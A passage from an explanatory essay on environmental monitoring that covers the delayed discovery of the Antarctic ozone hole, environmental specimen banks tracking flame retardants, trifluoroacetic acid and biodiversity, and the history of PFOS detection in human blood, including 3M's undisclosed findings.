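A height with 40 units in the first profile and 30 in the second would get 20. Later balloon flights showed that the extended profiles had the wrong shape in the lower stratosphere, but Bhartia and McPeters found that the errors in the resulting maps were not large.

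### From the flags to the map

The October 1983 readings went unprocessed for about eight months. Contamination had degraded the satellite's ultraviolet instruments within a year of launch, and an international panel had judged them unsuitable for detecting the small changes that models predicted. Around 1983, NASA found a way to improve the total-ozone record, but its computers were slow and tapes had to be moved physically.

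When the team finally processed the data in mid-1984, the number of readings flagged for low ozone jumped. They first suspected a fault in the satellite, which was well past its one-year design life, but soon ruled that out. They then checked the readings against ground measurements from the American station at the South Pole, which they had long trusted. The station's figures, held at the Canadian data centre that collected the world's ozone readings, showed about 300 Dobson units where the satellite showed less than 180.

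The South Pole figures were wrong because the observers had measured at the wrong wavelengths. NASA doubted a correct result in 1984 because of these figures, which the station's scientists withdrew in print in 1986. In October 1984 the station sent new readings directly to the NASA team, and these agreed with the satellite data. In December the team submitted an abstract for a conference in Prague. They presented their map there in August 1985, three months after the *Nature* paper, showing that the loss covered the whole continent. The *New York Times* printed a satellite image that November, and NASA's full paper followed in August 1986.

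Accounts of these months differ. In *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, an article on the blog RealClimate, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017) accepts most of the popular story but not the claim that nobody at NASA had noticed. Farman, however, said in a British Library interview that a reader quotes beneath Schmidt's article that NASA had flagged something like 70 per cent of its October data "but no-one was looking at it". In its list of frequently asked questions, NASA answers the popular story with "No, not exactly". The European Environment Agency, in its lessons from past hazards, presents the case as a failure of analysis.

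| Account | Lower limit | When NASA saw the problem | What happened to the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| McPeters, in the IMS Bulletin | 180 units | July 1984 | Flagged, kept and studied |
| NASA | 180 units | July 1984 | Staff noticed the unusual number of flags |
| Schmidt | 180 units | August 1984 or soon after | Flagged, noticed and investigated |
| Bhartia and McPeters | "Far outside" 200–650 units | June 1984 | Noticed within hours, analysed within days |
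| Farman's recollection | No figure | About January 1985 | Flagged, but nobody was told |
| European Environment Agency | No figure | Before the British paper | "Considered suspect and set aside" |

The two versions of the limit are compatible, since 180 is somewhat below the lowest profile. The dates conflict, ranging from June to August, but all fall well before May 1985. The conference abstract is better evidence than anyone's memory, because it dates from December 1984 and describes unusually low ozone in October 1983 and October 1984. NASA's scientists could not have submitted it if nobody had looked at the flags.

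Farman reasonably thought that NASA's software should have reported how much of each month's data it had disregarded. A few flagged readings scattered over the globe suggest bad transmissions, whereas a large cluster in one region and season needs an explanation. NASA's staff did notice such a cluster, but according to Farman they were not paid simply to look at the incoming data.

The European Environment Agency's phrase "set aside" overstates what happened, since the team spent months trying to confirm the readings. According to the agency, Farman himself wrote the chapter on CFCs and related gases for the same volume, so the harsher version may have come from him. The agency's warning that assumptions built into an analysis can prejudge its results is better supported, because the standard profiles assumed a lower limit on ozone.

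The limit had a more serious weakness, which gets less attention in these accounts. Between the mid-1970s and 1983, October ozone at Halley fell by a third, from about 300 units to about 200. A program that flagged only values below 180 would have accepted every one of these readings. Noticing the decline required comparing each October with earlier Octobers in the same place, as Shanklin did.

### Readings that the groups did not share

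On 10 October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA's Wallops Island centre, reporting values of around 200 units at Halley and asking whether satellites confirmed them. He wondered whether the 1982 eruption of the Mexican volcano El Chichón might be responsible. Wallops replied in November that it had passed the letter to a colleague who worked on ozone. Bhartia and McPeters found no record that this colleague contacted Goddard, the NASA centre in Maryland that handled the satellite data.

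In a comment on Schmidt's article, Shanklin explained that Wallops ran balloon studies, and that he had sent a separate query to the centre that collected ground readings for checking the satellites. That query went unanswered, "fortunately", he wrote, for the British claim to the discovery. Observers at the British stations had been taking extra measurements as the satellite passed overhead and sending them to NASA by radio telex.

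A prompt answer to Shanklin's letter in 1983 might not have settled much. Goddard had not yet processed that spring's data. Bhartia and McPeters say that values near 200 units would not have surprised anyone there, because satellites had occasionally recorded them over Antarctica since 1970. The surprise was the downward trend, which the letter did not describe.

The Halley readings could have helped more in mid-1984, when NASA's team was looking for a second station. NASA's scientists say that the Survey did not send the readings to the Canadian data centre, but the British document of 1981 says that it did. Shanklin's interview suggests that NASA is right about the recent years, since in 1999 he was still planning further corrections before depositing the data. Because of his caution, the team lacked the Halley readings, which agreed with the satellite and would have given it good reason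 to question the conflicting readings from the South Pole.

Japanese scientists had low readings too. Shigeru Chubachi measured ozone at Syowa station throughout 1982. His *Preliminary result of ozone observations at Syowa Station* (1984) is mainly about how the air moves, and its abstract highlights a sudden rise from 240 to 380 units within 34 hours on 28 October. Swings of that size show why Farman had been reluctant to trust October readings. Chubachi also reported many spring days at about 200 units to a conference in Greece in 1984. Martin Heimann, another reader of Schmidt's article, says that people there told Chubachi to check his calibration. According to NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*, scientists recognised the full significance only after the Halley paper.

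The next team at Syowa (Tsukamura, Yano and colleagues) also noticed a reduction in October ozone, and listed it among the remarkable features of the weather there in 1983. But Shanklin considered the Syowa record too patchy to establish a decline. He had looked at other Antarctic stations' published data before 1985, and most showed plausible decreases, though less clear than Halley's. Halley was also better placed to detect the hole, which tends to sit towards the Atlantic side of the continent.

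A second record was useful only if its errors were independent and someone had checked it. The South Pole instrument was independent of the satellite, but its operators' mistake delayed NASA by several months. Bhartia and McPeters nevertheless conclude that satellites need more good measurements from the ground and balloons, to build the standard profiles and to test surprising results. Schmidt blames poor communication between groups more than faith in algorithms, and the evidence mostly supports him.

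### How far the case supports open-ended monitoring

The discovery was a by-product of a record that the British had begun for weather forecasting and the study of atmospheric circulation. The record ran for about twenty years before ozone began to fall and for another eight or nine before the *Nature* paper. Much of the delay between the start of the decline and the paper came from the data backlog and from justified doubts about the October readings.

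NASA's satellite programme, by contrast, was designed to measure ozone, and by the late 1970s everyone involved knew about CFCs. This was much closer to targeted monitoring, and it detected the hole independently. Schmidt thinks that without Farman's paper, NASA, the South Pole group or the Japanese would soon have reported the loss. UKRI cites a 2015 analysis by the consultancy Deloitte, which estimated that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty limiting CFCs, would have come five to ten years later without the British discovery. That estimate is hard to reconcile with an abstract already submitted to a meeting in August 1985. On that evidence, the British were about three months ahead, although their paper also offered an explanation.

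The length of the Halley record mattered more for identifying the cause. After 1985, some scientists proposed that the roughly eleven-year solar cycle was reducing the ozone, and others that rising air was diluting it. The satellite series they relied on was too short to rule out a solar effect, but the Halley record covered more than one cycle and showed no earlier decline of this kind. Farman's team also had temperature and wind records that were evidence against a change in circulation. In 1987, instruments on aircraft detected reactive chlorine where ozone was disappearing. This supported a mechanism that Solomon and colleagues had proposed, in which reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds free the chlorine.

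Rowland and Molina had identified CFCs as a threat to the ozone layer eleven years before the *Nature* paper, so Farman had a likely cause as soon as he accepted the data. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after the paper was published. Bhartia and McPeters doubt that the discovery of the hole directly influenced the signing, since plans to restrict CFCs were already under way, but they think it did much to persuade the public and policy-makers to accept the phase-out.

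In MercoPress' *Forty years since the discovery of the ozone hole* (2025), Shanklin says that important discoveries sometimes come from watching for changes in what we think we already understand. His own case fits that description, but it involved one well-chosen variable, measured with the same type of instrument for decades, and a theory that gave people a reason to look again at old numbers. It is weaker evidence for measuring many things in the hope that one of them will matter. The record was also at risk in the early 1980s, when the British Antarctic Survey was looking for savings and considered ending the ozone measurements at Halley because nothing seemed to be changing.

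## Stored samples: environmental specimen banks

Later scientists could recalculate the numbers recorded at Halley, but they couldn't go back and measure something else in the air of 1956. With a stored sample, a chemist can test for substances the collector had never heard of, as Jensen did with the museum's eagle feathers.

An *environmental specimen bank* is an archive of biological and environmental samples kept under stable conditions for later analysis. The German Environmental Specimen Bank (2025) says that its samples let experts study problems that were "not measurable, not investigated or completely unknown" when the samples went into storage. Almost 30 such banks now exist, according to the German Environment Agency's *International Environmental Specimen Bank Group*.

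When chemists recognise a new pollutant, an archive going back forty years lets them measure in a few months whether it has been increasing, instead of starting to sample now and waiting a decade or two to find out. They can also test every year's sample in the same laboratory with the same instrument, which avoids the calibration changes that affected the ozone records. This works only if the samples have changed very little in storage.

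### Collecting, grinding and freezing

Europe's oldest bank is in Stockholm. According to the Swedish Museum of Natural History's *About ESB*, the bank's first samples date from the mid-1960s, and collectors have taken the same species from certain places every year since. From 1980 the bank has also stored everything that Sweden's national contaminant programme collects. By the museum's count, it holds tissue from more than 260,000 organisms, including fish, mussels, seabird eggs, moose and bears. Staff keep most of it at −25 °C, a smaller part at −80 °C, and feathers, bones, moss and eggshells dry at room temperature. Some animals come to the bank because, under a hunting law, certain rare birds and mammals belong to the state if anyone kills them or finds them dead.

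The German bank was set up to check whether chemicals laws worked, an idea that arose in the 1970s as West Germany prepared its first general law on chemicals. Trial operation started in 1979 and the bank became permanent in 1985, although the German Environment Agency's *Journeys in time for environmental protection* gives 1981 as the start. The bank now holds more than 500,000 samples. Collectors gather 15 kinds of specimen in 14 areas, from national parks to cities, and medical teams take blood and urine each year from 120 students in each of four towns.

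The planners chose species that accumulate pollutants and represent different levels of the food chain. A blue mussel filters about a litre of seawater an hour and retains many of the contaminants in it. Tree leaves catch pollutants from the air. For rivers, staff rear zebra mussels on stacks of plates and leave them in the water for about a year.

Collectors return to the same sites at the same time of year with sterile equipment. A leaf sample contains hundreds of leaves from at least 15 trees, and a North Sea mussel sample combines six collections made over a year. According to the German Environmental Specimen Bank's *Archive* page, collectors freeze the material at once in the vapour above liquid nitrogen and keep it below −150 °C on the way to the archive. Technicians there grind it while it is still frozen and divide the powder into portions of about 10 grams. They test some portions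 straight away for metals and other listed pollutants and store the rest.

One or two kilograms of powder yields 100 to 200 nearly identical portions, so a portion opened in 2040 should match one opened today. But grinding mixes the animals together, so nobody can later find out whether a few mussels carried most of the contamination. The Swedish bank keeps small fish and mussels whole, which preserves differences between individuals but makes it harder to repeat a test on the same material.

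### Flame retardants in breast milk

Stockholm researchers began measuring chlorinated pollutants in breast milk in 1967. Thirty years later, they used stored milk to trace a different family of chemicals, the polybrominated diphenyl ethers (PBDEs), which manufacturers added to plastics, foams and textiles as flame retardants. A PBDE molecule resembles a PCB, with bromine in place of chlorine and an oxygen atom between the two rings.

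The researchers tested pooled milk from eight periods between 1972 and 1997. The total concentration of PBDEs rose from 0.07 to 4.02 nanograms per gram of fat. Norén and Meironyté reviewed the results in *Certain organochlorine and organobromine contaminants in Swedish human milk* (2000), estimated that levels had doubled about every five years, and called for immediate measures. The first and last values alone give a slightly shorter doubling time:

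T = 25 × ln 2 / ln(4.02 / 0.07) ≈ 4.3 years

Over the same decades, chlorinated pollutants in Stockholm milk fell, halving in 4 to 17 years. A storage fault that raised or lowered every reading would not have produced opposite trends. But PBDEs alone might have decayed in the freezer, which would make the oldest milk look cleaner than it was and create a false rise in PBDEs.

A second study makes that unlikely. Fängström, Strid and Bergman (2005), in *Temporal trends of brominated flame retardants in milk from Stockholm mothers, 1980-2004*, tested some of the same pools with different methods and got similar results. They also tested newer milk. The table gives some of their figures for two PBDEs and another brominated flame retardant, HBCDD, in nanograms per gram of fat.

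| Year | BDE-47 | BDE-153 | HBCDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 0.12 | 0.037 | 0.084 |
| 1990, first pool | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 1990, second pool | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 1995 | 2.1 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 2001 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.54 |
| 2004 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.39 |

BDE-47, at first the most abundant of the PBDEs, peaked in the mid-1990s and then declined. Decay in storage can't explain the decline, because it would make newer milk look more contaminated than older milk. Two pools from 1990 each combined milk from 20 mothers of similar age, yet one contained nearly twice as much BDE-47 as the other. Someone comparing single pools from two different years could easily mistake a chance difference of that size for a trend, but it is too small to explain the seventeenfold rise between 1980 and 1995.

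Chemists had found PBDEs without the archive, reporting them in Swedish fish in 1981 and in German breast milk in 1988. The stored milk showed how levels had changed over time, and European regulators used that record. When the European Commission proposed a ban on pentaBDE, a commercial mixture of the lighter compounds, Commissioner Erkki Liikanen cited rising levels in breast milk "from unidentified sources" as one reason, edie's *Commission proposes ban on brominated flame retardant* reported. The European Union's *Directive 2003/11/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003) banned pentaBDE and the related octaBDE from August 2004, except in traces. Its preamble mentions breast milk, but also risk assessments that had separately found a need to reduce environmental exposure.

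By then the increase that worried the regulators had probably ended in Stockholm. Milk collected from 1997 to 2000 already indicated a decrease, mainly due to BDE-47. The ban was still reasonable, since these chemicals persist and BDE-153 was still rising until about 2000. But a retrospective study has no data from after its newest sample, so people may keep citing a trend that has since reversed.

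The milk was also little use for tracking decaBDE, the compound regulators were least sure about. The directive left this third product on the market while officials waited for better evidence on its environmental effects. Fängström and colleagues could not measure a trend for it because every pool contained too little. DecaBDE has a half-life of about 15 days in human blood and may pass poorly into milk. Blood serum would probably have been a better choice for the heavier compounds. Milk had worked well for PCBs and DDT, which persist in body fat, but a collection suited to those chemicals is poorly suited to tracking one that behaves differently.

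### Trifluoroacetic acid in leaves

The next case arose partly from the phase-out of CFCs after the discovery of the ozone hole. Some of the gases that replaced them break down in the air into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), a small fluorinated molecule that hardly degrades. Pesticides and industry are also sources. Rain carries TFA to the ground, where plants take it up with water and it accumulates in their leaves.

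Rain at Bayreuth, in Bavaria, contained about 0.1 micrograms of TFA per litre in 1995–96. A study published in 2020 found an average of 0.335 micrograms per litre across Germany. The two results suggested a three- to fourfold rise, but they were too far apart in time to show how it progressed. The German bank had collected leaves throughout the intervening years, and these could help fill the gap.

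Finnian Freeling and Marco Scheurer first tested archived beech and poplar leaves. Freeling and Käberich (2023) then extended the work to conifers and compared the results in *Langzeittrends für Trifluoressigsäure in terrestrischen Umweltproben*. Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) rose in all six series of leaves, significantly in statistical terms in five. It rose each year by 4.1 to 7.7 micrograms per kilogram of dry weight in beech leaves from national parks and rural forest, and by about 19 and 24 in poplar leaves from two urban regions. City air may contain more TFA, but poplars may also take up more than beeches do.

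The conifer study used 62 samples. In pine needles from the Leipzig region, TFA rose from 67 micrograms per kilogram in 1992 to 758 in 2022. In spruce needles from the Saarland, it rose from 58 in 1985 to 962 in 2021, then fell to 652 in 2022.

To test for a trend, Freeling and Käberich compared every sample with every later one from the same site. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in which the value rose, minus the number in which it fell, divided by the total number of pairs. The 31 pine samples make 465 pairs, and tau was 0.82, so the later sample contained more TFA in about 91 per cent of them. Because the test counts only the direction of each change, one unusually high year can't create a trend by itself.

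The two conifer sites are about 350 kilometres apart, yet their TFA levels rose and fell together from about 2006 to 2017. Weather and gases spread throughout the atmosphere could produce that pattern, but a leaking container or a local factory is unlikely to. Empty containers from the bank also contained no measurable TFA. However, when the laboratory retested pine needles from 1992, the result differed from the earlier one by 37 per cent, perhaps because the bank's portions were not perfectly uniform. An error of that size makes it hard to compare neighbouring years, but it is small compared with an elevenfold rise.

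This was a targeted use of the archive, since modellers had predicted rising TFA as early as 1998 and the rain measurements supported them. The leaf samples have not shown that TFA causes harm. Its acute toxicity is low as far as anyone knows, and Freeling and Käberich ask for better studies of long-term exposure. Their case for cutting emissions now rests on TFA's persistence, since nobody has an affordable way to remove it from the environment.

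### Feathers and DNA

Museum collections often go back further than specimen banks, but curators kept them for other purposes. Sun, Covaci and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal trends of legacy organochlorines in different white-tailed eagle (Haliaeetus albicilla) subpopulations*, measured PCBs and chlorinated pesticides in 264 feather samples. The Norwegian series ran from 1939 to 2015, the Swedish from 1967 to 2011 and the Greenland from 1984 to 2013.

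In Norway, PCB levels rose from the 1930s until the 1970s or 1980s and then declined. In Sweden, PCB and DDT levels stayed high throughout the 1970s, which suggests that they fell only after governments restricted the chemicals. The Norwegian record for DDT is shorter because museum curators used to treat skins and mounted birds with pesticides, possibly including DDT, to keep insects away. Sun and colleagues therefore used only frozen Norwegian specimens for DDT and a related group of insecticides. This cut the series from 76 samples to 23 and moved its start from 1939 to 1992, long after DDT had come into general use.

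The German bank's precautions against contamination unexpectedly made its samples useful as records of biodiversity. A leaf or mussel carries traces of DNA from organisms that lived on it or drifted past, and the cold that preserves pollutants also preserves this DNA. Junk, Hans and colleagues (2025), in *Archived natural DNA samplers reveal four decades of biodiversity change*, sequenced DNA from 550 archived samples of leaves, seaweed and mussels dating from 1985 to 2022. They distinguished 66,184 genetic types, which they used as rough equivalents of species.

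The number of types at a site rose in some communities, fell in others and stayed level in the rest. But in every community, types disappeared and others arrived faster than a model of undisturbed communities predicted. The newcomers included the Pacific oyster and a fungus that had infested poplars at both poplar sites.

The method recorded only whether a type was present. An insect could lose nine-tenths of its population and still count as present, so the result does not rule out a large fall in insect numbers. Junk and colleagues suggest that specimen banks could give early warning of invasive species and disease. That would require sequencing new samples soon after collection, whereas much of this DNA had been in storage for decades.

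### What can go wrong in storage

Samples can change even when the freezer works. *Impact of long-term cryopreservation on serum proteome and metallome*, a paper on medical collections, lists storage temperature, repeated thawing and time in storage as factors that significantly alter the composition of samples. It reports that more than 60 per cent of researchers have reservations about results from material stored for a long time. Proteins are more fragile than PCBs, so such changes matter less when measuring persistent pollutants than when looking for subtle signs of disease.

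Water can also escape from a badly sealed tube, as *Evaporation of serum after long-term biobank storage* warns. If a fraction *w* of the sample's volume evaporates and the pollutant stays behind, the measured concentration is

C′ = C / (1 − w)

If a stored sample loses one-fifth of its weight by drying out, the measured concentration of a pollutant will be 25 per cent too high. Older samples have had longer to dry out, so the error can create a false decline or hide a real increase. Reporting the pollutant per gram of fat, as the milk studies did, largely avoids the problem.

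Volatile substances are harder to study in stored samples, because they can evaporate before or during freezing and the body quickly breaks many of them down. Chemists can sometimes measure the breakdown products instead. Pluym, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of 18 mercapturic acids in urine samples*, tested 360 banked German urine samples from 2000 to 2021 for such products. But the method works only for chemicals with known breakdown products.

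Stored samples also run out. *A retrospective study of PBDEs and PCBs in human milk* (Fängström, Strid and colleagues, 2005) used archived breast milk from the Faroe Islands. Because whale meat is a major source of PCBs there, the researchers wanted three pools of milk from mothers with the same mix of diets. Each pool needed only two millilitres from each of ten mothers, but there was too little milk from 1994 to include a fourth woman who had eaten no whale meat, so the 1994 pool did not quite match the others.

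### Cost and the charge of hoarding

A sceptic might understandably call specimen banking hoarding, because the German bank pays to collect material every year and to keep hundreds of thousands of portions in liquid-nitrogen tanks indefinitely, partly for questions that may never arise.

The cost of using stored samples is easier to find than the cost of keeping them. Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, reports that the Federal Environment Agency is spending €1.2 million on a project to develop genetic methods for the archived samples. The UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology, in a catalogue of collections, says that the Swedish bank prices each request by the time needed to prepare the samples. Neither shows what it costs to maintain an archive for forty years.

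The banks' main defence is that they already use the samples. The German bank tests material before storing it and uses its archive to check whether restrictions on chemicals are working, so the archive is useful even if it never reveals an unexpected hazard. The Swedish bank considers loan applications five times a year. The Swedish Museum of Natural History's *Terms for lending materials from the Environmental Specimen Bank* (2023) require borrowers to send all their results and raw data to a national database, which should preserve unremarkable results as well as striking ones. This is a good reason to keep the samples that people request, but to justify the size of the reserve, the banks would need to estimate how many portions will ever be used.

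There is a case for keeping some portions closed, because analysis destroys the material and newer methods can get more information from smaller amounts. Junk and colleagues needed 0.2 grams of powder for each DNA extraction, so a 10-gram portion could supply fifty. But waiting can delay the discovery of a hazard. The Stockholm milk from 1972 contained PBDEs, nine years before anyone reported them in Swedish fish. An open-ended search of that milk in the 1970s might have found them first, if the instruments of the time could detect such small amounts.

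## What instruments can detect: fluorinated chemicals in wildlife and human blood

In 1968 Donald Taves, a researcher at the University of Rochester, reported that his own blood contained fluorine in an unexpected form. Chemists did not publish measurements of the individual fluorinated compounds in ordinary people's blood until 2001. In the meantime, laboratories tested wildlife and breast milk for persistent pollutants and froze samples for later use, but their methods for measuring DDT and PCBs were badly suited to these chemicals.

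The compounds belong to the per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), which contain carbon chains on which fluorine atoms have replaced all ("per-") or some ("poly-") of the hydrogen. There are more than 12,000 PFAS, including, by some definitions, the trifluoroacetic acid in the leaves in the German bank. The two that matter most here are PFOS (perfluorooctane sulfonic acid, C₈F₁₇SO₃H) and PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid, C₇F₁₅COOH). The American company 3M made both. Its Scotchgard fabric spray and Scotchban coating for food packaging contained chemicals that turn into PFOS in the body, and it sold PFOA to DuPont for making Teflon.

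### Why the usual methods missed them

Chemists test for PCBs by extracting them from fat with an oily solvent, then heating the extract so that it passes through a gas chromatograph as vapour. This procedure does not work for PFOS, which binds to proteins instead of collecting in fat, so its highest levels are in blood and liver. Oily solvents extract little of it, and its salts barely evaporate.

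Chemists could solve the last problem for PFOA by converting it into an ester, a related compound that evaporates more easily. But only someone who already suspected PFOA would have done this.

### An unexpected form of fluorine

Taves was studying fluoride, the form of fluorine that many towns add to drinking water. The standard method was to burn blood serum to ash and measure the fluoride in the ash. Taves found that only about a tenth of this fluoride would mix with radioactive fluoride added to the serum. The rest appeared only after burning, so it had probably been part of some larger molecule. Subtracting one measurement from the other gives the amount:

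organic fluorine = fluoride after ashing − fluoride without ashing

The unknown substance had already misled other researchers. They had compared people in towns with different amounts of fluoride in the water, found no difference in their blood, and concluded that the body regulates fluoride tightly. Much of what they measured was probably the unknown substance rather than fluoride from water, just as some of the "DDT" in early wildlife surveys was PCBs.

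Guy, Taves and Brey (1975), in *Organic Fluorocompounds in Human Plasma*, tested blood-bank plasma from 106 people in five cities. The concentrations are averages in micromoles per litre.

| City | Fluoride in water (parts per million) | Fluoride in plasma | Organic fluorine in plasma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albany, New York | under 0.1 | 0.38 | 1.2 |
| Rochester, New York | 1.0 | 0.89 | 1.6 |
| Corpus Christi, Texas | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
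| Hillsboro, Texas (4 people) | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Andrews, Texas | 5.6 | 4.3 | 1.1 |

All but two of the 106 people had measurable amounts of organic fluorine in their blood. Fluoride levels in blood rose with fluoride levels in the water, but organic fluorine levels did not, so the organic fluorine had to come from another source.

To identify it, the team purified 20 litres of pooled plasma and examined the product by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which shows how the atoms in a molecule are arranged. The spectrum resembled that of PFOA, except for the signal from the fluorine atoms nearest the end of the chain, so the end group might be different. The team mentioned a sulfonic acid, which is what PFOS is, as one possibility. The same purification of cow plasma did not yield the substance, so the laboratory equipment was not the source.

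The paper, published in 1976, plainly described "widespread contamination of human tissues" with compounds from commercial products. It listed fabric treatments, waxed paper and floor wax as possible sources. *Metabolic Handling of Perfluorooctanoic Acid in Rats* (Ophaug and Singer, 1980) described the existence of a second form of fluorine in human serum as generally accepted.

### The match that 3M made in 1975

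Guy had telephoned 3M in August 1975 to ask whether Scotchgard could be the source. G. H. Crawford, one of the 3M employees on the call, wrote in an internal memo, *Fluorocarbons in Human Blood Plasma* (1975), "We plead ignorance." Crawford had told Guy that Scotchgard was a polymer, not a fluorocarbon acid. Swanson (2019), the former Minnesota attorney general whose office sued 3M, told Congress that the company had misled the scientists.

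The memo is more ambiguous than that, and suggests Crawford had little more than a suspicion. He privately thought the least unlikely source was residue from a chemical that 3M sold to DuPont, though he called the idea "pretty far-fetched". He took care not to mention it to Guy, but he also recommended that 3M's analysts contact Guy's team and offer to help.

Within three months the company had a much better answer. According to 3M's *Chronology*, a confidential record that came out through litigation, the company's laboratory compared ten 3M compounds with the spectrum Guy's team had shown at a conference, and reported on 6 November 1975 that PFOS matched. 3M had the reference samples that Guy's team needed. It had also refused Taves's request to see its Scotchban petition to the US Food and Drug Administration.

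In September 1976 a 3M scientist told Taves that the company had found similar levels of organic fluorine in pooled Red Cross plasma but had not yet begun to isolate the compounds. The chronology's entry for that call does not mention the PFOS match, and in 1977 Guy and Taves were still naming PFOA. According to a colleague's 1998 notes, Richard Newmark, a 3M scientist involved in the work, said that company lawyers had urged his laboratory not to admit that the chemical was PFOS. Newmark has since said he remembers nothing about it.

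3M also tested its workers. Its *Organic Fluorine Compounds in Blood* (1977), prepared for a company committee, gives organic fluorine levels of 10 to 80 parts per billion for the comparison group and 510 to 38,800 for workers at the Chemolite plant. It reported no evidence of related health problems. Soon afterwards, company scientists found that a daily dose of 4.5 milligrams of PFOS per kilogram of body weight, far more than the public was taking in, could kill a monkey within weeks. In 1979 the toxicologist Harold Hodge advised 3M to find out whether the chemicals were present in people, and warned of "a serious problem" if levels were high and widespread and the chemicals persisted in the body.

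### Measuring one compound at a time

3M rediscovered the contamination in 1997. ProPublica's *How 3M executives convinced a scientist the forever chemicals she found* (2024) reports that an outside laboratory was measuring PFOS in factory workers and used Red Cross blood as the uncontaminated control, but the control kept testing positive. Kris Hansen, a 3M chemist who knew nothing of the work in the 1970s, had the job of finding the presumed mistake.

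She tested blood from more than a dozen blood banks and found PFOS in every sample. Her managers suspected the equipment, so she cleaned the laboratory, checked the syringes and tubes, and repeated the tests on the instrument maker's own machines. She needed human blood without PFOS to show that her method could give a negative result. Some samples from rural China in the 1980s and 1990s had none, and neither did blood collected before 3M began making the chemical. Swedish blood from 1957 did contain it. As with Jensen's eagle feathers, old samples taken for other reasons settled whether a new signal was real.

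*Compound-Specific, Quantitative Characterization of Organic Fluorochemicals in Biological Matrices*, published by Hansen, Clemen and colleagues in 2001, described a method for measuring fluorochemicals such as PFOS in serum. They added a positively charged compound to the serum, which paired with the negatively charged PFOS to form a neutral pair that dissolves in an organic solvent. A liquid chromatograph then separated the extract without vaporising it, and an electrospray turned the liquid into a mist of charged molecules that a mass spectrometer could weigh.

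The spectrometer selected ions of mass 499, which are PFOS molecules missing one hydrogen atom, broke them up, and measured fragments of mass 99. A fragment of mass 80 often gave a stronger signal, but an unidentified substance in some animal tissues also produced a fragment of that mass. The laboratory could still contaminate its own samples. Teflon liners in the caps of some storage jars were releasing PFOS and PFOA, so the team had to remove the liners.

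The team bought 65 samples of human serum from supply companies and found PFOS in all of them, at an average of 28.4 nanograms per millilitre (33 in a draft of the paper). Buck (2011), a review of PFAS terminology, credits this study with discovering the compounds in commercially supplied human blood. That is correct for the published literature, but 3M had found them about 25 years earlier.

### The phase-out and the wildlife survey

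In May 1998, 3M told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about PFOS in blood-bank samples. Two years later, after negotiations with the agency, it announced that it would stop making PFOS and related chemicals. In its press release, 3M (2000) credited "sophisticated testing capabilities", some only a few years old, with showing that the compound was widespread. Hansen's method was that new, but the company had matched the spectrum with equipment it owned in 1975.

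The EPA depended heavily on 3M's data. *Phaseout of PFOS* (Auer, 2000), an email from an EPA official to other governments, reported that PFOS had an estimated half-life of four years in people and had killed newborn rats in a two-generation study. It had also turned up in undosed laboratory rats because their feed contained fish meal. Auer thought that regulating PFOS would have been "difficult and time consuming at best". The agency's press statement gave 3M "great credit" for identifying the problem and coming forward.

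By then, university scientists had begun to test wildlife for fluorinated chemicals. *Global distribution of perfluorooctane sulfonate in wildlife* (2001), by Giesy and Kannan, was the first published global survey. *Global Biomonitoring of Perfluorinated Organics* (2001), by Giesy, Kannan and Jones, summarised results from about 1,700 archived tissue samples analysed since April 1999.

| Animals | Samples | Samples with detectable PFOS | Highest level (parts per billion) |
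|---|---|---|---|
| Mink | 200 | 100% | 4,900 (liver) |
| Marine mammals | 400 | 77% | 1,520 (liver) |
| Birds | 460 | 60% | 2,220 (plasma) |
| Land mammals | 50 | 50% | 200 (liver) |
| Fish and shellfish | 470 | 38% | 920 (muscle) |
| Frogs and turtles | 40 | 14% | 700 (liver) |

Polar bears in Alaska had 180 to 680 nanograms of the chemical per gram of liver. Albatrosses on Midway Atoll, in the middle of the North Pacific, had 3 to 26 nanograms per millilitre of blood plasma or serum, about a tenth of the level in cormorants and gulls around the Great Lakes. Seals from the Baltic had two to ten times as much in their blood as seals from the Canadian and Norwegian Arctic.

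PFOS also became more concentrated up the food chain. Carp from Saginaw Bay, Michigan, contained an average of 120 nanograms of PFOS per gram, and the livers of mink that ate them contained about 22 times as much. Testing only the water would have revealed little about how much PFOS fish-eating animals carried.

3M stopped making PFOS by 2002 but replaced it in Scotchgard with PFBS, which also persists. ProPublica, citing the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that virtually everyone now has at least one PFAS in their blood. The EPA set drinking-water limits for six PFAS in April 2024. In May 2025 it announced that it would keep the limits for PFOS and PFOA and intended to withdraw the other four. 3M promised in 2022 to stop making PFAS altogether by the end of 2025.

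### Whose ignorance was it?

No public monitoring programme discovered PFOS in human blood. Two academics with an interest in fluoride detected it without identifying it. 3M then identified it but kept quiet, and one of the company's chemists found it again 22 years later while checking a control sample. Regulators remained unaware in the meantime mostly because 3M did not share what it knew. A better instrument in a government laboratory would have been a slower way to learn about the PFOS than 3M answering Taves's questions.

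But the secrecy is only part of the explanation. Anyone could read in 1976 that people across the United States had industrial fluorine compounds in their blood. Regulators could have demanded the reference samples that Guy's team lacked, but there is little sign that they tried.

The wildlife findings are harder to classify. 3M researchers had documented PFOS and PFOA in fish in the 1970s, according to *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*, a medical review, although Giesy and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether wildlife was exposed before their survey. But until that public survey, nobody, including 3M, seems to have known that the chemicals had spread to polar bears and mid-ocean albatrosses.

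For toxicity, the best-known estimate of the delay comes from *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023), which compared 39 internal industry documents with the published literature. DuPont had a 1961 report of enlarged livers in rats, and by 1970 its files described PFOA as highly toxic when inhaled. Gaber and colleagues estimate that this was forty years before the public health community knew.

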